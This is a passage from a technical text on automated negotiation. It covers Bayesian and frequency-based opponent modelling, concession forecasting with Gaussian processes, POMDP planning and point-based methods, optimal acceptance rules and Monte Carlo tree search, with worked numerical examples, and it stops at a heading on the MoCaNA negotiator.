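The workshop that wants to buy a machine might know that the seller likes high prices and late delivery, but not which matters more to the seller. The seller opens with €10,000 and delivery in six weeks, its favourite offer under either ranking, so the workshop learns nothing about the weights. The seller then offers €10,000 with delivery in two weeks, which is worth 0.67 to the seller if price matters more and 0.33 if delivery does. Under the assumed schedule, the offer should be worth 0.95 to the seller, which is closer to 0.67. The workshop's belief that price matters more therefore rises from 50% to 65% if $\sigma$ is 0.5, or to 98% if $\sigma$ is 0.2. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that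 an agent too certain of the opponent's tactics may reach incorrect results.

Among offers that are equally good for itself, the agent uses the belief to choose the one with the highest expected utility for the opponent. It lowers its own target only when it can't improve the offer for the opponent in this way. In a test with four issues, a dealer using this method ended with a utility of 0.83 and the buyer with 0.76. A conceding dealer with no opponent model ended with 0.64 and the buyer with 0.56.

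With $n$ issues and $m$ possible shapes per issue, there are $n! \times m^n$ types, or about 35 trillion for ten issues and five shapes. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore describe an approximation that keeps a separate distribution for each weight and each shape, and updates each distribution as if the others were at their current averages. With five possibilities for each weight and each shape, ten issues need only 100 probabilities, but the agent can no longer represent links between issues, such as "if price matters most, delivery does not". On a ten-issue problem, the learner still reached a good deal, though without prior knowledge of the domain it sometimes made offers that were considerably worse for both sides than its earlier ones.

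Frequency counting needs no list of opponent types. It assumes that an opponent keeps proposing the values it likes and rarely changes its position on the issues it cares about. *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker, 2021) uses a common version. It scores each value by dividing the number of times the opponent has proposed it by the count for the most frequent value on that issue. It weights each issue by the share of offers that contain the issue's most frequent value, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

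Suppose that in ten offers the seller asks for €10,000 eight times and €9,000 twice, and proposes six weeks six times and two weeks four times. The unscaled weights are 0.8 for price and 0.6 for delivery. The workshop then estimates the seller's utility for €10,000 with delivery in two weeks at

$$\frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6}}{0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.86$$

The true figure is 0.8. The method takes little computation and is still in use. The agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) updates a frequency-based model of preferences with every bid and models the opponent's bidding strategy separately. But counting gives a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, so an agent that plans with a POMDP needs a separate step to turn the counts into a belief.

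Messages can supplement the offers as evidence. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* assumes that the probability of an opponent expressing a preference for an issue equals that issue's share of the total weight. If the seller in the example says that price matters to it, the remark is twice as likely under the price-first ranking, and the workshop's belief rises from 65% to 78%. The method assumes that such remarks are broadly truthful. If the workshop instead assumed that sellers choose half of these remarks at random, its belief would rise only to 72%.

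In the experiment, six parties negotiated over a sports facility, and only 3 of 720 possible deals were acceptable to all of them. When every party used both offers and messages, all six agreed in 62% of 500 runs, compared with 56% using offers alone and 37% with no explicit preference model. With messages, the average squared error of the estimated scores fell from 189 to 159, but for one opponent, the mayor, it rose from 112 to 159. Deals acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto, also became slightly less common, falling from 92% to 89%.

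An agent can also ask its partner about their preferences. The agent in *ASTRA* (2025) does this early, checks its inferences against the partner's behaviour and revises them as the partner says more. If the answer is unclear, it assumes the partner's preferences are the opposite of its own, which is a strong starting belief to adopt without evidence.

A more accurate opponent model does not always lead to better deals. *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* (Johnson and Gratch, 2020) reports an experiment in which 232 people negotiated a salary package with a program. The program ranked people's priorities more accurately when it used their offers as well as their statements, but joint points did not rise significantly overall. Joint points were highest when the program's offers clearly showed its own priorities and it did not use what the person's offers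 revealed. Accuracy and payoff therefore need to be measured separately, and *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) gives guidelines for choosing measures for each kind of opponent model.

### Forecasting concessions directly

Predicting how far and when an opponent will concede may be more useful to an agent than knowing why. In *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*, Williams, Robu and colleagues forecast concessions without defining any opponent types. Their agent scores each incoming offer by its own utility function and keeps the best score from each ten-second window. It then fits a Gaussian process to these scores. This statistical method extends a curve through past points and gives a mean and standard deviation for the predicted score at each future time.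 The standard deviation usually increases for times further in the future.

The agent uses the forecast to find the future time at which the opponent's offers have the highest expected value after discounting. For that time, it chooses the demand that maximises utility multiplied by the chance of acceptance. It then lowers its current target in a straight line towards that demand, and repeats the calculation after the next window.

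Suppose the forecast for the chosen time has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the opponent will accept any demand up to the level it has reached by then. Demanding 0.6 succeeds half the time and yields 0.30 on average. Demanding 0.48 succeeds about 88% of the time and yields about 0.42 on average, close to the best possible. The agent therefore demands less than the forecast's mean because the forecast is uncertain.

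Williams, Robu and colleagues report in *IAMhaggler2011* that an agent using this method came third in the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a tournament for negotiating programs. However, the forecast is not enough for a POMDP, because it predicts concessions from time alone, while $M$ has to give the probability of a reply after each action the agent might take. If an opponent concedes only because the agent has been conceding, the forecast cannot predict what will happen when the agent stops.

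### Changing opponents and continuous types

An opponent may also change its strategy during a negotiation. In *Learning to Negotiate Optimally in Non-Stationary Environments*, Narayanan and Jennings represent this with a Markov chain whose states are the opponent's possible strategies and whose switching probabilities can vary over time. The buyer in their model keeps several hypotheses about these probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule as offers arrive, and chooses its best response to the predicted mix of strategies. In their tests, the method converged within 24 negotiations on average, so it suits repeated dealings with the same opponent better than a single encounter.

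If the agent already knows the switching probabilities, it can apply the same idea within one negotiation. Before each update, it moves some of its belief from each type to the others. Suppose it is 99% sure that an opponent is tough, and then sees two offers that are each six times as likely from a soft one. With fixed types, its belief in "tough" falls to 94% and then 73%. If it assumes a 10% chance of a switch in either direction before each offer, that belief falls to 58% and then 18%. Allowing for switches helps the agent detect a real change much sooner, but also makes it overreact more to an odd offer from an opponent that hasn't changed.

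When a type consists of several continuous quantities, such as a reservation price, a rate of concession and a weight for each issue, the agent can't list every combination. A particle filter approximates the belief with a random sample of complete types, called particles. When a reply arrives, the filter weights each particle by how probable that reply would be from an opponent of that type. It then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights, which duplicates particles with high weights and drops most of those with low weights. It usually shifts the copies slightly to keep them varied. The amount of computation depends on the number of particles instead of the number of possible types. However, the sample may contain no particle close to the true type. If the types close to the true one have a total prior probability of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 particles drawn from the prior will contain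 none of them about 37% of the time.

### Recognising a known strategy

Many programs use published strategies, so an agent could try to identify its opponent's. Li and colleagues took ten strategies, eight of them from competition finalists, and recorded their negotiations with a tit-for-tat agent. They converted each negotiation into a series of utilities and changes in utility, and trained a neural network to identify the opponent's strategy from it. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. When the network knew the domain and the set of preferences the opponent might have, its average accuracy was 39% after 20 rounds, 67% after 80 and 92% after 100.

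The deadline was also at round 100, so the agent identified its opponent best when it could no longer use the result in that negotiation, though the result could still help in a later one with the same opponent. Li and colleagues suggest that most of the finalists stay tough until the end and only then behave differently. When they trained the network on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy after 100 rounds was between 40% and 72%.

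Recognition also depends on how many different offers the opponent can make. One of their domains had only 18. An opponent that ranks these strictly and steps down through all of them can concede only 17 times, so at least 82 of its 100 offers aren't concessions, and it can look much like an opponent that never concedes. The network also assigns one of its ten labels to every opponent, even one using a strategy it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues leave open what to do about opponents that disguise their strategy.

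### How errors in the model show up

Hindriks and Tykhonov note that the belief may barely change when several opponent types predict almost the same offers, so the agent needs more evidence to tell them apart. They also suggest using a persistently flat belief to guide the agent's strategy. If the opponent's offers seem random, the agent might stop trying to learn and hold out for an acceptable offer.

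A patient opponent can look like one with a tight limit. Suppose two sellers both open at €120. One has a reservation price of €110 and concedes at an even rate. The other would go down to €80 but concedes along a Boulware curve with $\beta = 1/3$. Halfway to the deadline both ask for €115, and up to that point their prices never differ by more than €2. At the deadline they are €30 apart. A buyer who can pay at most €100 should leave the first seller and wait for the second, but has almost no basis for telling them apart when deciding whether to wait.

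If the buyer's model contains both types, its belief will rightly remain divided between them. If the model contains only sellers that concede evenly, the buyer will misread the patient one, inferring limits of €117.50, €110 and €97.50 from the offers at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the time. A reservation price is supposed to be fixed, so an estimate that keeps drifting in the same direction is a sign that the assumed concession curve is wrong.

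The error can also be large and stable. Chang and Fujita (2023), in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, measured how well estimated utilities correlated with an opponent's true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. One opponent conceded so early that, a tenth of the way through the negotiation, its offers were worth only about 0.2 to itself. Hindriks and Tykhonov's scalable Bayesian model, which assumes that opponents concede gradually, reached a correlation of −0.30 because it treated offers the opponent disliked as offers it liked. A frequency model reached −0.48, since this opponent spent most of the negotiation repeating values it did not want. More data did not help the Bayesian model, whose correlation over the last 250 of 5,000 rounds was −0.32.

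Chang and Fujita replaced the fixed schedule with a looser assumption, that an opponent seldom makes an offer better for itself than its previous one. A type becomes less likely only when the new offer would be better for that type than the previous one. Against the early conceder, this raised the correlation to 0.78. All 27 opponents in their tests conceded over time, apart from random noise, so the assumption suited them. It could fail against an opponent that hardens its position after a generous start.

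A type with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Suppose the supplier's true limit in Zeng and Sycara's example is 80, which the buyer has ruled out. Following the 17% rule, the supplier asks for about 94. A supplier with a limit of 100 would not ask for so little, so the buyer becomes almost certain that the limit is 90. The buyer offers 90, the supplier accepts, and the buyer never learns that it could have paid 10 less. Zeng and Sycara's theoretical guarantee that learning does no harm in the long run holds only if each player gives some probability to the strategy its opponent actually uses. They acknowledge that real negotiations rarely meet such conditions and may end long before beliefs converge. Narayanan and Jennings also assume that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list.

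The denominator of Bayes' rule provides a partial check on the list of types. If it is unusually small for several replies in a row, every type on the list is predicting badly, even if the belief has settled firmly on one of them. The modeller can build this check into the belief by adding a catch-all type that spreads its probability over all possible replies. Suppose the catch-all starts at 2% and gives each reply a probability of 0.02. If two replies arrive that every other type gives a probability of only 0.001, the belief in the catch-all rises to 29% and then to 89%. The catch-all can't predict what the opponent will do next, but when its probability is high, the agent should stop relying on forecasts from the other types and perhaps return to a fixed concession schedule.

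## Computing a policy exactly when the model is small

A belief gives the probability of each opponent type. To choose an offer, the agent must also weigh what the offer could earn now against what the agent could learn from the reply. If the model is small enough, it can do this exactly by working backwards from the deadline.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

Since a belief holds everything relevant from the past, Kaelbling and colleagues treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. Let $V_t(b)$ be the best expected payoff with belief $b$ and $t$ decisions left, and let $b_{a,o}$ be the belief after action $a$ and reply $o$. Starting from $V_0 = 0$,

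$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V_{t-1}(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second is the value of continuing, averaged over all possible replies. The equation has no separate term for information, so information adds value only if it leads to beliefs from which the agent can do better.

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program can't work through them one at a time. Kaelbling and colleagues solve this problem with policy trees. A policy tree is a complete plan, with a first action, a next action for each possible reply, and so on to the last round. Against a known type, each tree has a definite expected payoff. Against an unknown type, its payoff is the average of these figures weighted by the belief, which is a linear function of the belief. The agent picks the best tree, so

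$$V_t(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma_t} \sum_s \alpha(s)\, b(s)$$

where each vector $\alpha$ lists one tree's payoff in every state, and $\Gamma_t$ is the set of these vectors. With two types, every tree is a straight line on a graph of payoff against belief, and the value function is the upper edge of all the lines.

### Solving the two-price example

In the earlier example, a seller with no costs can ask 60 or 100 in each of two rounds. The buyer's limit is 100 with probability $p$ and 60 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9.

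In the last round, asking 60 earns 60 and asking 100 earns $100p$ on average, so the seller should ask 100 only if $p$ is above 0.60.

In the first round, asking 60 again earns 60. If the seller asks 100 and the buyer refuses, the refusal proves that the limit is 60. The seller then asks 60 in the second round, which is worth 54 today. Asking 100 first is therefore worth

$$100p + 54(1-p) = 54 + 46p$$

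This is more than 60 once $p$ exceeds 6/46, or about 0.13. The threshold is lower than 0.60 because a refusal now costs only 6, the loss from selling a round later, whereas a refusal in the last round costs the whole 60.

| Plan | Payoff if limit is 60 | Payoff if limit is 100 | Expected payoff at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask 100, then 60 | 54 | 100 | 77 |
| Ask 100, then 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

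Asking 100 twice is never better than asking 100 and then 60, so the seller can drop that plan from the list. At $p = 0.5$, the second round raises the value of the negotiation from 60 to 77.

A seller who knew the buyer's limit from the start would earn 80 on average at $p = 0.5$. Knowing the limit is worth 20 to a seller with one round left but only 3 to a seller with two, who can learn it by asking for 100 in the first. If the seller could instead spend the first round on a question that revealed the limit, it would earn 0.9 × 80 = 72 on average, less than the 77 from asking for 100 immediately.

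A less predictable buyer makes the high price less attractive. If buyers with a limit of 100 refuse that price 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, a refusal lowers the seller's belief from 0.5 to 0.23 instead of to zero. Asking 100 first is then worth $54 + 32.2p$, and the threshold rises to about 0.19. A buyer who refuses because they expect a lower price needs a different analysis, since the refusal rate then depends on the seller's own policy.

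### Why larger models defeat exact methods

In a negotiation over 21 possible prices where each side names a price in every round, a plan for three rounds has to specify a move for 1 + 21 + 441 = 463 situations. Even if the agent chooses only among the 21 prices, there are about $10^{612}$ such plans.

Exact algorithms avoid listing them all by building each round's vectors from those of the round after it. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe the basic procedure. For each action, it combines the immediate reward with one existing vector for each possible reply, in every possible combination. The number of new vectors can therefore reach

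$$|\Gamma_t| = |A|\,|\Gamma_{t-1}|^{|\Omega|}$$

With two actions and two replies, the number of vectors can grow from 2 to 8, 128, 32,768 and then 2.1 billion in the fifth round. The algorithm can discard any vector that isn't the best for any belief. In the two-price example, only two of the eight remain. But finding the vectors to discard is slow, since each check requires solving an optimisation problem, and in practice the number that remain often still grows exponentially.

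Pineau and colleagues distinguish two reasons POMDPs are hard to solve. The "curse of dimensionality" is that a belief needs a probability for every hidden state. The "curse of history" is that the number of possible sequences of actions and replies grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In a negotiation where only the opponent's type is hidden, the curse of history is usually the bigger problem.

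A fast algorithm that solves every POMDP is unlikely to exist. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, while ordinary MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which no fast general algorithm is known. Accepting a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in the worst case. According to a summary in *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes Modeled As Generators of Probabilistic Regular Languages* (2009), a fast algorithm with a guaranteed approximation would imply that P = PSPACE.

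Without a deadline, the problem is harder still. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given payoff over an infinite horizon, even with discounting. Discounting does allow approximation, because the agent can ignore rounds so distant that they hardly affect the total. These are all worst-case results, and a particular negotiation can be far easier.

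### Planning for selected beliefs

An agent that starts from a known belief will encounter only some of the possible beliefs, so it can concentrate on those. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced a method for this in *Point-based value iteration* (2003). It works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of beliefs, such as the agent's initial belief alone, and a vector that underestimates every payoff.
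2. For each belief in the set and each action, find the existing vector that gives the best continuation after each reply. Combine these with the immediate reward to get a new vector.
3. For each belief, keep only the vector of the best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once for every round of the negotiation.
5. Simulate one step forward from the beliefs in the set, add some of the new beliefs this produces, and return to step 2. Stop when time runs out or the policy is good enough.

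The number of vectors never exceeds the number of selected beliefs, so each update takes polynomial time. In the two-price example with $p = 0.5$, the seller needs only two beliefs, the initial one and the certainty that follows a refusal of 100. With these, the method finds the correct value of 77. It never stores the plan of asking 100 in the last round, because that plan isn't best for either belief. If a seller with one round left used the same vectors at $p = 0.7$, it would value its position at 60 instead of the correct 70.

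Pineau and colleagues prove that the error in the value is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\delta_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta_B$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest selected one, measured by adding up the differences in probability. This guarantee is weak for bargaining. With rewards between 0 and 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, it allows an error of 1,000, though no deal is worth more than 100. The proof allows for a reward in every round. A negotiation pays only once, and redoing the proof on that basis makes the bound ten times smaller, but even then the distance has to fall to 0.01 to guarantee an error of at most 10. In practice the method did well with few beliefs, sometimes fewer than there were states. It handled problems with about a thousand states, roughly ten times as many as more traditional methods.

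### When to accept

Some parts of a negotiation have enough structure to be solved exactly with much less computation. In *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag and Hindriks (2013) consider only the decision to accept. They treat the utilities of incoming offers as random draws, on the grounds that an opponent who doesn't know the agent's preferences can't control how good its offers are for the agent. In the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, only 25% of moves were better for the other side than the previous offer.

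This makes acceptance an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent sees offers one by one and can't return to an offer it has refused. Let $v_j$ be the value of refusing when $j$ more offers will come. The agent should accept an offer if it is worth at least $v_j$. If no more offers will come, refusing is worth nothing, so $v_0 = 0$. Otherwise the agent will get the next offer or the value of refusing that one too, whichever is higher:

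$$v_j = E\big[\max(X_{j-1}, v_{j-1})\big]$$

Here $X_{j-1}$ is the utility of the next offer, after which $j-1$ remain. Suppose offers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The next offer falls below $v_{j-1}$ with probability $v_{j-1}$, and the agent then refuses it and has a position worth $v_{j-1}$. Otherwise the agent accepts, and gets $(1+v_{j-1})/2$ on average. Adding the two cases gives

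$$v_j = v_{j-1}^2 + (1-v_{j-1})\frac{1+v_{j-1}}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v_{j-1}^2}{2}$$

| Offers still to come | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if worth at least | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.695 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.981 |

In simulations against an opponent that proposed random splits of a pie, this rule earned 86% of the pie in 10 rounds and 98% in 100, as the theory predicts. It beat every competition agent tested. Its advantage over simpler rules is largest when time is short. With two offers, the optimal rule earns 0.625 on average and the best fixed threshold earns 0.593; with 100 offers, they earn 0.981 and 0.969.

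Baarslag and Hindriks left discounting for later work, but it is easy to add and considerably changes which offers to accept. A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the right-hand side of the recursion by 0.9, and the threshold then never rises above about 0.63, however many offers are still to come.

When the range of offers changes over time, the same backward calculation works with a different distribution for each round. If the last offer will fall between 0.4 and 0.8 and the one before it between 0.2 and 0.6, the agent should wait for the last offer, because it averages 0.6, which is the most the earlier one could be.

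When an opponent's future offers were unknown, Baarslag and Hindriks estimated the distributions of those offers with the Gaussian process forecasts described earlier. Using the forecasts directly made the agent hold out for too much, because the method forecasts the best offer in each time window rather than a typical one. A cruder version assumed that offers would be spread evenly between zero and an optimistic forecast of the best one. In six scenarios against opponents that conceded on a schedule, this version did significantly better than all the other agents that lacked perfect information.

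In these experiments, the opponents ignored the agent's counter-offers and could not accept them. The theory also assumes that the current offer reveals nothing about later ones. Suppose one more offer will come, and the agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be generous, with offers spread evenly from 0 to 1, or stingy, with offers spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. An offer of 0.4 is twice as likely from the stingy opponent, so the agent now expects the next offer to be worth only 0.33 and should accept. If it knew the opponent was generous, it would expect 0.5 and should refuse. The acceptance threshold therefore depends on the agent's belief about the opponent, which makes the problem a POMDP again.

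### Which offers to make, and in what order

The reverse problem is to choose the agent's own offers when it knows how likely the opponent is to accept each one. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues, in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, assume that these probabilities are independent, so that refusing one offer doesn't affect the chances of another. If offer $x_i$ has utility $U(x_i)$ and the opponent accepts it with probability $p_i$, a sequence of $k$ offers is worth

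$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\, U(x_i) \prod_{j<i} (1-p_j) \;-\; c(k)$$

where $c(k)$ is the cost of a negotiation of that length. They prove that an agent should always make its chosen offers in decreasing order of its own utility, whatever the acceptance probabilities. The order matters only if the opponent would accept both of two offers, and then the agent wants to have made the better one first.

Suppose the workshop that wants to buy a machine has time for two offers, both with delivery in two weeks. It thinks the seller will accept €9,000 with probability 0.4 and €10,000 with probability 0.8. These deals are worth 0.8 and 0.6 to the workshop, and its reservation value is 0.5. Offering €9,000 first gives an expected utility of 0.668, compared with 0.604 for offering €10,000 first.

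To choose which offers to include, the agent can add them one at a time, each time picking the one that raises the expected payoff most, and stop when no addition helps. This greedy procedure is optimal if the penalty for each extra round is at least as large as the penalty for the one before. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of possible offers.

When the parties divide a pie and the opponent accepts a demand of $x$ with probability $1-x$, the best demands are 0.5 with one offer left, 0.625 with two and 0.695 with three. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues show in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information* that these equal the acceptance thresholds above. They match because, if continuing after a refusal is worth $w$, the best demand is $(1+w)/2$ and the position is worth the square of that demand, which leads to the same recursion.

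Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues compared the greedy procedure with three past competition winners and a simple conceding agent. In a domain with 1,600 possible deals and 15 rounds, it averaged 0.95, while the others averaged between 0.85 and 0.89. With only 27 possible deals, it tied for first at 0.88. The greedy procedure was the only agent that made optimal use of the true acceptance probabilities, so the test measures the benefit of planning with a perfect opponent model, which no real negotiator has.

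Independence is a strong assumption, since a buyer who refuses one price will usually refuse a higher one too. Suppose the two-price example had a third round and a third price of 90. At $p = 0.5$, a model with independent probabilities would still give 90 a 50% chance of being accepted after a refusal of 100, although the refusal shows that the buyer can't pay more than 60. Offering 100, 90 and then 60 would earn 74.3 on average, less than the 77 from offering 60 immediately after 100 is refused. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues recommend updating the probabilities and recalculating the plan every round, which would correct this mistake. But the agent would still not choose an offer for what the reply might reveal, as a POMDP planner can.

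### Paying to learn what the user wants

An agent that negotiates for a user may also be unsure what the user wants, and asking takes up the user's time. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, define the value of a question as the expected payoff of the best plan after hearing the answer, minus the payoff of the best plan without it. The agent should ask only if this value outweighs the bother to the user.

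In their example, an agent trades energy with a neighbour on behalf of a user called Alice and has time to offer both of two possible deals. Deal $x$ has a known utility, for instance 0.7. The utility of deal $y$ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, so it averages 0.75 and the agent plans to offer $y$ first. The agent can ask Alice whether $y$ is worth more than 0.75. If she says yes, the plan stays the same. If she says no, the average for $y$ falls to 0.625, and the agent should offer $x$ first. That change gains 0.075, but only if the neighbour would have accepted both deals. If the neighbour accepts each with probability 0.5, the question is worth

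$$0.5 \times 0.075 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.009$$

If $x$ were worth 0.6, neither answer would change the plan, so the question would be worth nothing. If the agent had time for only one offer, the question would be worth about 0.019, twice its original value, because the agent could no longer fall back on the other deal.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested an agent that could choose among 258 yes-or-no questions, with 10 rounds to make offers. It earned more than agents that picked questions only to reduce their uncertainty about the user. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as each question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. Planning a whole series of questions is intractable in general, so the agent evaluates each question as if it were the last and can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Baarslag and Gerding's *Optimal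 Incremental Preference Elicitation During Negotiation* presents an earlier model, in which the agent spreads its questions over the negotiation and decides at every stage how much more to ask.

### What keeps a negotiation solvable

The size of an exact computation depends more on the opponent's possible replies than on the number of prices. Suppose a seller can post any of 21 prices in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer accepts any price up to a fixed limit. The seller's belief then depends only on the lowest price refused so far, so there are at most 22 possible beliefs in each round and 440 values to calculate. If the buyer can instead reply with any of 21 counter-offers, there are 441 combinations of price and reply per round, and up to 17 trillion histories after five rounds. Many of these histories may lead to the same belief, but only if the opponent model doesn't depend on most of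 their details.

The number of types has a similar effect. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 286 possible beliefs for 4 types and about 8 trillion for the 84 types counted earlier. An agent would encounter only a small fraction of them, so point-based methods may still work, but a table covering every belief is infeasible.

An exact policy is easier to compute when the deadline is short and the opponent's behaviour does not depend on the agent's policy. If the opponent adapts to that policy, the agent has no fixed model to solve. The planner also cannot solve the model exactly when a language model plays the buyer, even with two buyer types and three rounds, so it has to search for a good offer by simulation.

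## Searching ahead with simulations when the model is large

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) plans only for the situation the agent is in now. Before each offer, it simulates many ways the negotiation could continue, records the results in a tree, and runs more simulations of the moves that have produced good results so far. It needs only a simulator that can reply to any move, such as a language model playing a buyer. The agent can stop the search at any time and use the best move found so far.

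### One simulation in four steps

A node in the tree stands for a sequence of moves and replies, such as "asked 100, buyer refused". It stores the number of simulations that have reached it and their average payoff. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: move down the existing tree, choosing the agent's actions by a formula that favours high averages and rarely tried actions.
2. Expansion: on reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
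3. Simulation: play on to the end of the negotiation by a simple rule, such as asking random prices. This part is called a rollout.
4. Backpropagation: update the average payoff of every node along the path.

An agent could skip the tree and average random rollouts for each possible offer, but it could then choose the wrong price. In the two-price example, the buyer's limit is 100 with probability $p$ and 60 otherwise. If the second price is random, half the rollouts ask for 100 again after a refusal and earn nothing, so a refusal seems to be worth only 27 after discounting. Asking for 100 first then appears to be worth $27 + 73p$, which exceeds 60 only if $p$ is above 0.45, whereas the correct threshold is 0.13.

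Tree search makes the same mistake at first. But after a few refusals the tree contains a node for the second round, where the search finds that asking 60 earns more than asking 100. The average for asking 100 first then rises towards its true value of $54 + 46p$.

The usual selection formula is called the upper confidence bound. If $N$ simulations have reached a node and $N(a)$ of them chose action $a$, with average payoff $\bar V(a)$, the score of the action is

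$$\bar V(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}$$

Suppose that after 20 simulations, asking 60 has an average of 60 over 8 visits and asking 100 has an average of 77 over 12. With an exploration constant $c$ of 20, the scores are

$$60 + 20\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{8}} \approx 72, \qquad 77 + 20\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{12}} \approx 87$$

so the next simulation asks 100. If the averages stayed the same, the search would not try 60 again until it had run about 1,040 simulations. With a constant of 100, it would return to 60 after only four more. A small constant saves effort when the early averages are right, but it can leave a good offer neglected for a long time after a few unlucky simulations. At the end of the search, the agent ignores the exploration bonus and makes the offer with the highest average.

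### Sampling the opponent's type

Ordinary MCTS assumes that the agent can see the state. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) adapts it to hidden states with an algorithm called POMCP. Each simulation begins by drawing a state from the agent's current belief, which in a negotiation means drawing an opponent type. The simulated opponent behaves as that type throughout. The search does not use the type to choose the agent's moves, since each node contains only what the agent would have seen.

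In the two-price example, every simulation that reaches "asked 100, buyer refused" has a buyer with a limit of 60. The average payoff at that node therefore already accounts for the refusal, and the search doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule separately.

After the agent makes a real offer and receives a real reply, the matching node becomes the root of the next search, and POMCP discards the rest of the tree. The types that reached this node in simulation form the new belief. To collect more of them, the agent can draw types from the old belief, simulate each one's reply to the offer, and keep those whose reply matches the real one. This is slow when the reply was unlikely. If its probability was 0.02, collecting 1,000 types takes about 50,000 attempts. Adding slightly altered copies of the types keeps the sample varied, as in the particle filter described earlier.

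Silver and Veness prove that if the belief is correct and the number of rounds is finite, the averages converge to the values of the optimal policy. None of their tests was a negotiation. In one, with 247,808 possible states, a robot searched a map for valuable rocks. With one second per move, POMCP scored 20.0 and rollouts without a tree scored 8.7. A conventional planner scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of advance computation. On a map with over 7 million states, too large for the conventional planners, POMCP scored 15.3 and the rollouts 7.6.

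In the game Battleship, however, the tree was only slightly better than plain rollouts. Silver and Veness explain that the actions differed little in value while the results of single simulations varied a lot. Bargaining over a fine price grid can be as difficult. At $p = 0.5$, asking 100 and then 60 earns either 100 or 54, with a standard deviation of 23. If two offers vary that much and their true averages differ by 1, telling them apart takes about 4,200 simulations of each. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second, but if a language model plays the buyer and takes a second per reply, 4,200 simulations take over an hour.

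### Continuous offers and replies

The selection formula gives an untried action an infinite score, so the search tries every possible offer once before it repeats any. If prices vary continuously, it never repeats one, and the tree never grows past its first level. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a node with $N$ visits at most $kN^{\alpha}$ children. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the search considers 10 offers after 100 simulations and 100 offers after 10,000.

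The opponent's replies cause the same problem, and the search can limit them in the same way. But Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) prove in *POMCPOW* that this fix makes POMCP plan as if it will know the hidden state after one step. When no two simulated replies are alike, each reply node contains only the type that produced it, so the search plans the rest of the negotiation for that type alone.

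Suppose a seller has two rounds and the buyer is equally likely to have a limit of 60 or 100, but now leaves for good if the price is above that limit. Asking for 60 in the first round earns 60, and asking for 100 earns 50 on average. The seller can also spend the first round on a question that costs 1 and reveals the limit, or on small talk, which is free but reveals nothing.

| First move | True value | Value if the search assumes it will know the type |
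|---|---|---|
| Ask 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Question | 71 | 71 |
| Small talk | 54 | 72 |

The flawed search chooses small talk because it assumes the right price will be known afterwards. More simulations don't help, because its estimate converges to 72.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's algorithm, POMCPOW, keeps many types at each reply node and weights each by how likely it was to give that reply. Both types are equally likely to give any answer to small talk, so the weights stay equal and the search correctly values small talk at 54. But to calculate the weights, the agent needs the probability that each type would give the reply, which a black-box simulator does not provide. If the buyer is a language model, a modeller could sort its messages into a few categories and estimate the probability of each category for each type.

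### MoCaNA, a negotiator built on tree search

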